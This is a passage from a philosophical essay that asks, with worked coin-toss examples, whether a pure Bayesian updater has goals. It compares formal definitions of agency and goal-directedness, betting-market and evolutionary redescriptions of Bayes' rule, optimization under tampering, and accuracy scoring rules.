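| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.620 | 0.694 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 only | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The wheels give no reason to prefer one row over another. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that one might have to look outside the machine, for instance at what its designer intended. Their definition also leaves out the real source of the inputs, so if somebody connected the counter to a doorbell, all four interpretations would remain consistent, even though the beliefs about a coin that they attribute to the machine would be false.

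The equation does exclude some interpretations. The machine that stores only k cannot be weighing biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A head followed by a tail returns it to its starting state, so its credences would have to return to 1/3 each. But Bayes' rule gives 0.281, 0.439 and 0.281, because a fair coin is more likely to give one head and one tail.

### Trivial interpretations

The last row of the table is a trivial interpretation with only one hypothesis, which has credence 1 in every state. Evidence cannot change that credence, so the consistency equation reduces to φ(s | h) = φ(s | h), which is true of any machine. Every machine therefore has at least one Bayesian interpretation, and we learn nothing about a machine from the fact that it has one.

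Some machines have only uninteresting interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input could take a machine with discrete states from any state to any other, its credences must be the same in every state. The result depends on whether each transition is possible, not on how probable it is. So if a faulty counter had a one-in-a-billion chance per toss of jumping to any reading, it would lose every interesting interpretation in the table, though nobody watching it would notice a difference. Real machines have faults, so a useful version of the test would have to allow approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave to future work.

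The equation has a loophole when an interpretation gives an input zero probability. Bayes' rule then doesn't prescribe a posterior, so the equation allows any new credences. For example, someone who interprets the counter as certain that the coin is two-headed can attribute any credences to it after a tail.

### Solving a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method from beliefs to goals. They write that "a Bayesian reasoner is not an agent", because it has no goal and no actions that could achieve one. This is a more technical version of the argument from a missing role.

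For an agent they also require a solution to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP describes a decision-maker who cannot see the state of the world directly. It consists of

- a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of sensor values
- the probability of each next hidden state and sensor value, given the current hidden state and action
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action.

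The decision-maker updates credences about the hidden state and tries to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An optimal policy π* gives the best action for each set of credences. A machine with outputs then has an interpretation as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its credences must update consistently, now allowing for the effects of its own actions, and its output in each state m must be the best action for the credences in that state:

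output(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Biehl and Virgo propose using the term "agent" for the machine together with the POMDP. The machine does not need to receive the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

The worked example comes from a 1978 paper by Sondik. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation, m is the machine's credence that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0, so the machine takes action 1. In the POMDP, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the sensor value 1 has probability 0.2 if the state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. If the sensor value is 1, Bayes' rule gives a credence in state 1 of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, and the machine's formula for changing m gives the same result. This is above the threshold, so the machine takes action 2. If the next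 sensor value is 2, m falls to 0.110 and the machine goes back to action 1.

Action 1 scores 4 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, while action 2 scores 0 and −3. Biehl and Virgo label these numbers rewards, but they make sense only as costs, because the machine takes the lower-scoring action whenever it is certain of the state. Sondik's title refers to "discounted costs". If only the next step mattered, the machine should switch actions at m = 0.2, where the two expected costs are equal. But it already takes action 2 at m = 0.15, where the expected cost is −2.55 for action 2 and −2.80 for action 1. At least part of the reason is that action 2 makes state 1, where costs are higher, less likely at the next step, with a probability of 0.415 instead of 0.455.

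The threshold reflects future consequences because Sondik did the planning. The machine only compares m with a constant, so it is doubtful that the machine itself meets the informal definition of an agent.

A coin counter with an output seems to meet Biehl and Virgo's definition easily, though they do not discuss one. Suppose the counter has a display that shows its credence in heads, so that it reads 0.62 after one head. Suppose also that the hidden state is the coin's bias, the action is the number on the display, and the reward is minus the squared difference between them. The best number to show is the average of the three biases, weighted by the credences, which is also 0.62. The counter therefore solves a POMDP in which the goal is accuracy.

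A machine can also qualify more easily. If every reward is zero, all actions are equally good, so a counter whose display always showed 7 would pass. It would be like the machine with an idle decision routine and all its utilities at zero, except that it wouldn't need a decision routine. Even the bare counter passes if we treat it as having one constant output, since no better output is available.

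### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a formal version of this permissiveness in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They ignore a system's internal workings and consider only its behaviour, meaning how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. An observer proposes a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that supplies the system's inputs, reacts to its outputs, and at each step may produce a success signal that the system cannot detect. The observer may attribute this world to the system, as its beliefs and goal together, if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of at least one success in that world.

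On this definition, every system has some interpretation with a goal. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal, even random behaviour. A deterministic system also has an interpretation in which only its actual behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it makes success impossible. For the counter with a display, success would require showing 0.620 after one head, 0.694 after two, and so on. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), proves the result for deterministic systems and its converse, that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal if there are no limits on the alternatives.

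The paper doesn't treat such interpretations as useful explanations. It describes the lack of any way to rank interpretations as a crucial missing component of its framework, since Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more productive for some systems than for others. The theorem doesn't refute the claim that a pure updater has no goals, because that claim allows that someone could describe the updater as if it had one.

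Their account of updating is more of a challenge, because it mixes beliefs with goals. Suppose a system succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, and otherwise fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which has happened. On the second step, action A would succeed in X and action B would succeed in Y.

The optimal system chooses B, although ordinary conditionalisation leaves a credence of 0.9 in X, which seems to favour A. The goal is to succeed at least once, and a system in X has already done so, so the overall chance of at least one success is 1 with B and 0.9 with A. The system therefore acts as if it were certain that it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. It conditionalises the attributed beliefs on the inputs, the outputs and *not having succeeded yet*, even though the system has no evidence of failure.

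If the goal had been to succeed as often as possible, A would have been the better choice, since it brings a further success with probability 0.9. So the beliefs an observer should attribute after the first step seem to depend on the goal the observer has attributed, and the observer cannot separate out a purely factual update. The paper shows that changing the imagined world so that success can happen only once restores the separation. The system can then have an ordinary credence of 0.9 in X and still choose B, because X no longer offers anything. The behaviour is the same, but the description of the world, rather than the update rule, now includes the fact that an earlier success makes later ones worthless.

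Judging by behaviour alone, whether a system updates in a value-free way is thus partly the observer's choice. This matters less for the argument about the pure updater, because that argument concerns the steps inside the system. The counter's wheels turn when the coin lands and do not respond to any success signal, real or imagined. But the result makes it harder to show from the outside that a system only updates.

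### The regulator theorem

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) presents a related result about systems that keep something within bounds, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Many robots and simulated creatures seem to be counterexamples, because they do their tasks without an apparent model. The 2025 theorem instead holds that a good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

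The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the acceptable joint states of system and environment. The system is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the pair never leaves once it has entered. When the system is in state x, its "beliefs" are that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x, and its "goal" is satisfied if the environment is in one of the states that G pairs with x. This version uses sets of possible states rather than probabilities. The theorem is that a system is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs update consistently, can be true for at least one state of the system, and always imply that the goal is satisfied.

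The paper gives a doorstop as a trivial case. A doorstop has only one state, so its beliefs never change. The paper contrasts it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue.

They do not mention counters, but the coin counter falls between the two. Let G contain the joint states in which the wheels match the numbers of heads and tails so far. If the wheels start correct, they stay correct, so R can be the same set. The counter's goal is then accuracy, and its beliefs change with every toss.

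But if the heads wheel starts one too high, it will stay one too high forever, so the counter is an equally good regulator of *being wrong by one*. An observer can pick either goal, provided the counter started in the right place for it. Unlike the counter, a thermostat corrects disturbances, which the definition does not require. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 15°C, the thermostat brings it back, whereas a counter knocked out of step never recovers. Virgo and colleagues are clear that the observer supplies the goal, and the counter shows how little the machine constrains that choice.

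### Agent or device

The definitions so far concern whether a goal-based interpretation is possible. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg instead ask how probable it is. They compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing some utility function with the hypothesis that it is "just a device", and use Bayes' rule to calculate a credence in each. Their prior favours utility functions that are simple to describe, and they assume that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random choices.

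A bare counter has no behaviour to observe, so the comparison would never move from its prior. With a display attached, it would probably come out as a device. The rule "count the tosses and show the resulting credence" already predicts every reading. An agent hypothesis needs a utility function, and if it also allows, say, a 1% chance of a random choice, it makes 100 correct readings only about 0.37 times as probable as the device rule does. (This application is an extrapolation, and the details would depend on how one encodes the hypotheses.)

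McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to this approach, since every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal. The theorem is a serious objection to looking for behaviour that *only* an agent could show, but a less serious one to a comparison that penalises complicated goals. The goal of doing exactly what the system does is no simpler than the device rule, so such a comparison gives it no advantage. The comparison still depends on choosing the two classes of hypotheses in advance, which McGregor and colleagues object to in their companion paper.

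### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Their measure applies to a causal diagram in which someone has marked one variable as a decision and another as a utility. For each level of success that is attainable, they find the behaviour that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. They then take whichever of these best predicts the actual behaviour, and calculate how much better it predicts than uniform guessing does:

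score = average of [log P(decision | inputs) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of options. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

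Two results proved in the paper give opposite answers for the coin counter, though the paper does not apply them to such a case. A uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum score, and a system scores zero for any utility its decisions cannot affect.

If the display shows two decimal places, it has 101 possible readings. The decision is the reading after one toss, and the utility is that reading's accuracy about the next toss, measured by squared error. If the diagram gives the coin the same three equally probable biases, the best readings are 0.62 after a head and 0.38 after a tail, which the display shows. The score is therefore log 101, or 4.62, the highest possible. If the decision stays the same but the utility is instead 1 when the coin lands heads, the score is 0, because the display has no effect on the coin.

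The test doesn't need the display. If we mark the number stored in a pure updater's memory as a decision and add its accuracy to the diagram as a utility, the updater also scores 4.62 when it rounds to two places. If we leave accuracy out, the diagram has nothing for the number to affect. The updater is the same in both diagrams, so the high score cannot be evidence that it cares about accuracy. We can conclude from the score that the updater's numbers would be very good choices for something that did care about accuracy.

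Part of the problem is that the measure compares goal-seeking with random behaviour. Orseau's group compares it with the behaviour of a simple device, so the same display can look like a device on their test and get the maximum score on this one. A thermometer would also score highly if we treated its reading as a decision. Because the measure doesn't depend on whether the system does well or badly, a display that always showed the *least* accurate number, 0.00 after a head and 1.00 after a tail, would also score 4.62. MacDermott and colleagues mention this property and suggest using a minus sign for anyone who wants to avoid it.

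Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more generally that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. At least one of their examples fails. They say the definition is too permissive because random wandering is indistinguishable from seeking cheese in a maze that has none. But the measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0, as they concede in a footnote, which seems right.

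Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Likewise, the display's goal might be accuracy about the next toss or about the coin's bias. With squared error, the best reading is 0.62 in both cases, so both goals get the same score, and more tosses would never distinguish them.

### Whether the counter would adapt

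Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), propose a criterion closer to the informal definition of an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to a change in how its outputs affect the world. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that someone first has to label each variable in the causal diagram as either part of the ordinary course of events or a mechanism that governs those events.

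The counter's readings are ordinary events, and the rule that produces them is a mechanism. Suppose somebody connects the display to a magnet so that any reading above 0.60 makes the next toss land tails. The coin lands heads, the display shows 0.62, the magnet produces a tail, and the display falls to 0.50. The reading changed because the tosses did, but the rule stayed the same. A system that selected readings for accuracy would have shown 0.60 after the first head and left the magnet off. By this criterion, the counter isn't an agent, with or without a display.

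That answer assumes that somebody simply built the counter with this rule. Biehl and Virgo note that Kenton's criterion also depends on how a system came into existence. Suppose an engineer had instead tried thousands of display rules on real tosses and kept the one with the smallest average error. Without a magnet, these trials could produce the same counter. If the magnet had been attached during the trials, the engineer would have kept a different rule, so the rule depends on what the readings cause. The built counter and the selected counter have identical wheels and displays, but the selected one seems to qualify as an agent under the criterion. Since the counter never changes its own rule after the trials, it seems more natural to attribute any agency to the engineer's trials.

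## One coin toss redescribed as minimisation, betting and selection

After one head, the updater's credences in the three hypotheses about the coin change from 1/3 each to 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The usual description is that the updater multiplies its credences by the likelihoods and rescales. The new credences also minimise a certain function, and they match the wealth of three gamblers after a bet and the make-up of a population after one generation. Minimising, gambling and competing to survive all sound more purposeful than multiplying. If these descriptions are correct, perhaps the updater had a goal all along that the usual description obscured.

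### The lowest point of a function

To describe updating as minimisation, we need a measure of how far one set of credences is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For credences q and p in the same hypotheses,

KL(q, p) = Σ q(h) × ln[q(h) / p(h)],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if q and p are the same and positive otherwise.

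Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, showed that Bayes' rule solves a minimisation problem. Apart from a term that is the same for every q, the quantity to minimise is

F(q) = KL(q, prior) − Σ q(h) × ln P(E | h).

The KL term penalises moving q away from the prior. The rest measures how badly q fits the evidence, and it is smaller when q puts more probability on hypotheses that made the evidence probable. After one head, four candidates for q compare as follows.

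| Credences in 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | KL from the prior | Misfit to the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.128 | 0.565 | 0.693 |
| 0.043, 0.269, 0.688 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.762 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.099 | 0.223 | 1.322 |

Keeping the prior adds no divergence but fits the head badly, while jumping to certainty fits the head well but adds too much divergence. The posterior has the lowest total of any set of credences, not just of these four. Its total is −ln P(E), which here is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

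Zellner treated the prior and the likelihoods as the input to a rule, and the posterior and the probability of the data as its output. He then looked for the rule whose output contains as close as possible to the same amount of information as its input, and found that Bayes' rule makes the two exactly equal. In a comment printed with the article, the physicist E. T. Jaynes welcomed the result, arguing that a good inference procedure should neither ignore information nor add false information. His argument gives a statistician a reason to choose Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the rule itself has a goal.

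Solomon Kullback, one of the two people the divergence is named after, commented that the proof was unnecessary. Zellner's full criterion is KL(q, posterior), which is obviously smallest when q is the posterior. In the table, for example, the total for 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688 exceeds the minimum by 0.069, the KL divergence of those credences from the posterior.

Kullback's point leads to the general objection that any function minimises something. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly rate also minimises the squared difference between the amount it prints and that product. McGregor and colleagues' theorem that every system has some interpretation with a goal is similarly permissive.

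The objection is a little unfair, because one can write F(q) without mentioning the posterior, and its two terms usefully show that Bayes' rule balances staying near the prior against fitting the data. But the updater only multiplies three pairs of numbers and rescales the results. This gives the lowest total without the updater working out the total for 0, 0 and 1 and rejecting it.

The theorist also chooses F. Zellner pointed out that someone who trusted the prior and the data to different degrees could weight them differently and would get a different rule. For instance, doubling the weight of the misfit term moves the minimum after one head to 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688, the same probabilities the ordinary updater reaches after two heads.

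Another commentator, José Bernardo, preferred to treat inference as a decision about which credences to report, with a utility that rises with the logarithm of the credence given to the truth. The best report is then the Bayesian posterior. Zellner replied that this result was fundamentally different from his own, in which "no utility considerations enter". As Bernardo noted, the mathematics is nearly the same. So we can't tell from the posterior being a minimum whether anything wants to reach it.

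Some programs really do minimise F. When an exact posterior would take too long to calculate, a statistician can have a program start with a rough q and adjust it repeatedly to lower F, a method called variational inference. Like the device that generates and scores candidate triples, such a program considers alternatives, which premise 3 rules out. But it ranks them by a formula that contains only the candidate credences, the prior and the likelihoods. It doesn't consider what would happen in the world if it adopted one set of credences and not another. Someone could still say that its goal is a low value of F in its own memory, and by that standard a program that homes in on a square root has a goal too. (Neuroscientists call F the free energy, and the theory of active inference extends its minimisation to a creature's actions.)

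### Three bettors with fixed opinions

The betting description starts with people who undoubtedly have goals. Lena thinks the coin lands heads with probability 0.2, Omar thinks 0.5 and Ruth thinks 0.8. Each has a third of the money, and they trade tickets that pay one dollar if the next toss is heads.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse markets of this kind. A Kelly bettor stakes whatever share of her wealth makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she thinks heads has probability p and the ticket costs a smaller amount m, she stakes

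(p − m) / (1 − m)

of her wealth on heads. If p is below m, she stakes (m − p) / m on tails.

The price at which purchases balance sales is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Since they start with equal wealth, the price is 0.5. Ruth therefore stakes 0.6 of her third of the money on heads, which is 0.2 of the total, and Lena stakes the same amount on tails. Omar thinks the price is right, so he doesn't bet. The coin lands heads and Lena's 0.2 goes to Ruth, which leaves Lena with 0.133, Omar with 0.333 and Ruth with 0.533.

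These are the posteriors, because a head multiplies each bettor's wealth by p/m, which is the likelihood divided by P(E), as in Bayes' rule. The new price is 0.62, the updater's credence that the next toss will be heads. Omar thinks heads is too expensive at that price, so he bets on tails. If a second head comes up, he loses and his wealth drops to 0.269, as does the credence in the fair-coin hypothesis.

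Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors whose estimates of an event's probability were spread at random between 0 and 1. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 trials, the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly, although no bettor had changed her estimate. They describe the market as having a "composite agent" that updates by Bayes' rule.

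They also prove that the market predicts nearly as well as its best bettor. They score a forecast by its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds that of any one bettor by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the money that bettor started with. For Lena, Omar and Ruth the limit is ln 3, or 1.10, even if a malicious person picks the results of the tosses. The updater has the same guarantee. The proof uses little more than the fact that nobody can end up with more than all the money, so it doesn't need to assume that the updater is trying to predict well, though the result may make it look that way.

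If this description revealed a goal in the updater, the goal might belong to the hypotheses, since they correspond to the bettors. The result depends on what the bettors want, and it matches the posterior only if their utility is logarithmic. If they only wanted the highest expected winnings on the next toss, Ruth would stake everything on heads and Lena everything on tails. One head would leave the three bettors with 0, 0.333 and 0.667, and Lena could never bet again. If they cautiously staked half the Kelly amount, they would have 0.233, 0.333 and 0.433.

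But once we have settled on that utility function, we can replace it with a simple rule. A Kelly bettor can spend a fraction p of her money on heads tickets and the rest on tails tickets, whatever they cost. (A heads ticket and a tails ticket together are as good as a dollar in cash.) A clerk could follow this rule for Ruth without knowing what she wanted. The 0.8 hypothesis does even less, because it is a row in a table with a fixed likelihood, and there are no alternative bets to choose from.

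There is also no definite number of bettors. Suppose Lena and Omar merge into one bettor who has two-thirds of the money and thinks heads has probability 0.35. After a head, she has 0.467 of the money, the same share Lena and Omar would have had together. If she also updates her own probability by Bayes' rule, to 0.414 after this head, the market price on every later toss will be the same as it would have been without the merger. We could also split Ruth into twins. An updater can therefore be described as two bettors, three or four. It would be strange for it to contain several agents if there were no fact about how many.

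The remaining candidate is the market as a whole. Its prices become accurate without being chosen for their accuracy. They settle where purchases balance sales, and the people whose trades produce them want money. The updater has a number that corresponds to the price, but it has no participants who want anything.

### Markets made of programs

We can calculate the posteriors without Lena, Omar and Ruth, but the traders in logical induction are part of the method. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One such statement might be that a particular very distant digit of π is a 7.

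A trader in this method is a program that takes the prices of statements as input and outputs orders to buy and sell them. At each step, the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders would make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. It uses these prices as its probabilities. At these prices, no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If distant digits of π have no pattern that such a trader could exploit, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 0.1.

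The traders don't need to want money, although this description makes them sound like little profit-seekers inside a mind. The algorithm includes every trading program of the permitted kind, including one that always buys, one that always sells, and countless others that trade at random-looking intervals. It limits how much each trader can lose, so traders with bad rules lose their influence over prices, and those whose rules happen to work keep it.

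A logical inductor isn't a pure updater, because its prices don't have to change by conditionalisation. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay about how a learner can turn feedback into improvement, mentions logical inductors as a way to avoid the Bayesian assumption that the learner's hypotheses contain at least a "grain of truth".

Coalitional agency, a proposal from 2025, extends the idea of an internal market to agents in general. In this proposal, an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and these consist of smaller ones in turn. They would make predictions through a market much like the one in logical induction, choose actions by auction, and settle their values by voting. Averaging the smaller agents' forecasts, with more weight on the more confident ones, would be simpler, but each agent could then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence.

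If this proposal is right, it supports the claim that the updater has no goals. It identifies an agent's beliefs with the prices in its internal market and its goals with the results of its votes. Lena, Omar and Ruth have a market but hold no auctions and take no votes. The updater they imitate would therefore have beliefs without goals, even if we counted every hypothesis as a small agent. The market would also have no purpose, because a hypothesis can't exaggerate. The proposal is still a sketch without a formal theory, so it is weak evidence either way.

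### Likelihood as fitness

Now suppose a plant comes in three equally common varieties. They leave an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seedlings per plant in a wet year, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in a dry year. After one wet year the population is half its former size, and the varieties make up 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 of it.

Biologists describe such changes with the replicator equation. In its simplest form, a variety with share x and fitness f has, in the next generation, the share

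x′ = x × f / (average fitness).

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches this to Bayes' rule term by term. The population corresponds to the prior, fitness to the likelihood, average fitness to P(E), and the next generation to the posterior. Bayes' rule is a special case because in nature a variety's fitness may depend on how common the others are. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same correspondence and describes updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment".

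The lack of variation matters because natural selection needs new variants to produce eyes, or animals that hunt. Selection accumulates the useful variants, and the things in biology that look most like goals come from this accumulation. Without new variants, selection only changes how common each existing variety is, so three kinds of plant can never become a fourth.

*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes a version of the correspondence that includes mutation. It applies when the thing the hypotheses are about may change, for example if somebody might secretly swap the coin between tosses. Before each toss, the updater should then move a little credence from each hypothesis to the others, much as mutation turns some members of one variety into another. But the model fixes in advance how much credence moves and where, and the list of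 hypotheses stays the same, so this kind of mutation can't produce anything new.

It also matters where in an evolutionary model the Bayesian reasoning takes place. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) contrasts its model with others in which the players of a game use Bayes' rule to work out an opponent's strategy. Those players have something to win, and selection acts on how well they reason. In the paper's model, the replicator equation performs the update. The coin example resembles the paper's model, since the plant varieties don't reason about rain.

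Harper stresses that the replicator equation requires no biological assumptions, and that some famous theorems about natural selection are mathematical facts that happen to model it. It is therefore hard to see why credences would have goals just because the equation describes both them and living things. The formula for compound interest describes both bacteria and bank deposits, but that is no reason to think deposits have the needs of bacteria.

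*The Credit Assignment Problem* suggests that evolution and prediction are more closely linked, because both get the direction of change "for free". Plants that leave more seedlings become more common without anyone judging them, and a toss that lands heads shows directly which hypotheses predicted heads better. Learning how to act is harder, because someone who takes one action doesn't find out what the others would have led to. Artificial selection isn't given a direction either, since a dog breeder has to decide what to breed for.

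One could argue that the updater's designer acts as a breeder. Shalizi notes that most of the paper's results would still hold if a different measure of error replaced the likelihood. A designer could even multiply each credence by how pleasant the hypothesis would be if true. The steps would be the same, but the updater would gradually become certain of the most pleasant hypothesis. It moves towards the truth only because the designer chose to multiply by likelihoods. That choice may well have served a goal, but the goal was the designer's, as with the choice of priors.

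### Tampering with the credences

All these descriptions fit the same numbers, so another approach is to interfere with the updater and watch what it does. A person pushed off a path usually walks back to it. Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of targets, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

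His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess partway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as an optimizing system, because it ends up in the same place after a push, but a satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

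Suppose the coin's true bias is 0.8, and the updater currently finds 0.5 and 0.8 equally probable. Somebody then opens its memory and shifts the odds to 1000 to 1 in favour of 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. On the logarithmic scale, the average change per toss is

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193.

To undo the tampering, these changes must add up to ln 1000, or 6.91, which takes about 36 tosses on average. Luck matters a lot. 29 heads and 7 tails would multiply the odds by about 1,360, but 28 heads and 8 tails by only 340.

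So the updater, together with the coin, passes Flint's test. Its target is near-certainty in the 0.8 hypothesis, and it gets there from any starting point that gives this hypothesis some credence. A credence of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying it by a likelihood still gives zero. If the tamperer sets the credence in 0.8 to zero, the updater becomes more and more confident that the coin is fair, since 0.5 is the closest bias left on its list. Flint says that a system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin of attraction, which has happened to the updater here, although it goes on updating as before.

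Passing the test doesn't make something an agent. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and the ball in the valley has no goals. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki about agent foundations, also counts simple systems that settle into a stable state as optimizers, but treats agents as a more interesting class. Flint's definition applies to the whole system. He thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

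A thermostat is a better comparison than a ball, since many people are tempted to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. If someone opens a window, the thermostat turns the heating on *because* the reading is too low, and the room is soon about as warm as an identical room whose window stayed shut.

The updater does not recover in this way. Its odds will always differ by a factor of 1000 from those of an identical updater that nobody has tampered with and that observes the same tosses. After a typical run of 36 tosses, the tampered updater is back to even odds between 0.5 and 0.8, while the other favours 0.8 by 1000 to 1. After another 36, their odds are 1000 to 1 and a million to 1. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.6 whether they are right or far off, so nothing in the updater responds to the error.

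The error seems to go away because the data pile up. The tampering had about the same effect as seven or eight tails that never happened. The coin counter would never remove such tails from its total, but after a thousand real tosses they would hardly matter. The two updaters' credences become practically equal for the same reason, since odds of 1000 to 1 and a million to 1 both mean near-certainty.

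If "correcting an error" just means getting closer to the truth on average from wherever one starts, then the updater corrects errors, but in that sense a ball rolling downhill also corrects its position. With credences of 1/3 each and a true bias of 0.8, the updater's KL divergence from certainty in the truth is 1.099. A tail on the next toss would raise it to 2.015, but the average after one more toss is 0.906. Harper shows something similar for the replicator equation: if a population is close enough to a stable state, its KL divergence from that state always falls, as the ball's height does.

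Flint also asks whether a tiny internal change would give a system a new target, and here the updater seems more like an agent than the ball in the valley does. Flipping one sign in a robot's code might make it push a ball to the top of a hill instead of the bottom, but redirecting the ball in the valley would require reshaping the valley. If we change the updater's multiplication sign to a division sign, it moves just as reliably towards the hypothesis that predicts the tosses worst, which for this coin is 0.2. Flint suggests that changes of this kind may point to something like agency, but one small change also makes a sorting program sort from Z to A. The change shows that something in the updater sets its direction, but not that the updater chooses how to get there.

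The robot and the updater respond differently to obstacles. If there is a barrier across the valley, a capable robot lifts the ball over it, while a ball on its own stops. Likewise, if the tosses end immediately after the tampering, the updater keeps odds of 1000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis for as long as it exists, because it cannot get another toss and has no step for seeking one.

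## A believer who could gain accuracy by changing the world

If a pure updater has a goal of its own, accuracy is the most natural candidate. Its credences usually move towards the truth as observations accumulate, and there is a theorem that conditionalisation is, in a certain sense, the most accurate way to change them.

Philosophers became interested in accuracy partly because they were dissatisfied with betting arguments, which seem to identify the wrong fault even for people who mind losing money. Pettigrew (2020), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, reports Igor Douven's view that practical considerations alone cannot establish any rule for credences. On this view, a defender of Bayes' rule has to find an epistemic flaw in the alternatives, such as leaving people further from the truth.

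### Penalties for inaccuracy

The basic idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to treat a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A scoring rule is a formula for grading that estimate once the truth is known. The two best-known rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Both are penalties here, so a lower score is better.

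The Brier score squares the difference between each credence and the truth value, then adds up the results (or, in some papers, averages them). After one head, the updater's credences in the three hypotheses about the coin are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. If the true bias is 0.8, its penalty is 0.133² + 0.333² + 0.467², or 0.347. If the true bias is 0.2, the penalty is 1.147. The logarithmic score, which is the log loss from the betting market, is −ln of the credence in the true hypothesis, or 0.629 in the first case and 2.015 in the second. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily, since a credence of 0 in the true hypothesis gets an infinite penalty.

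Both rules are proper, meaning that a person minimises her expected penalty by reporting her real credence, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose her credence that the next toss is heads is 0.62. If she reports 0.62, her expected squared error is 0.236. Reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 1 would raise it to 0.38. A rule that penalises plain distance from the truth is not proper. Her expected penalty would be 0.471 for the honest report but only 0.38 for a report of 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.

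### The accuracy theorem on one coin toss

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy. They compare updating rules, each of which specifies in advance what credences to adopt after every possible observation. For the coin, the possible observations are heads and tails. The table compares four rules under the prior, which assigns 1/3 to each hypothesis. Each rule's response to tails mirrors its response to heads.

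| Credences in 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after a head | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 (conditionalise) | 0.587 | 0.970 |
| 0.043, 0.269, 0.688 (overreact) | 0.623 | 1.057 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 (ignore the toss) | 0.667 | 1.099 |
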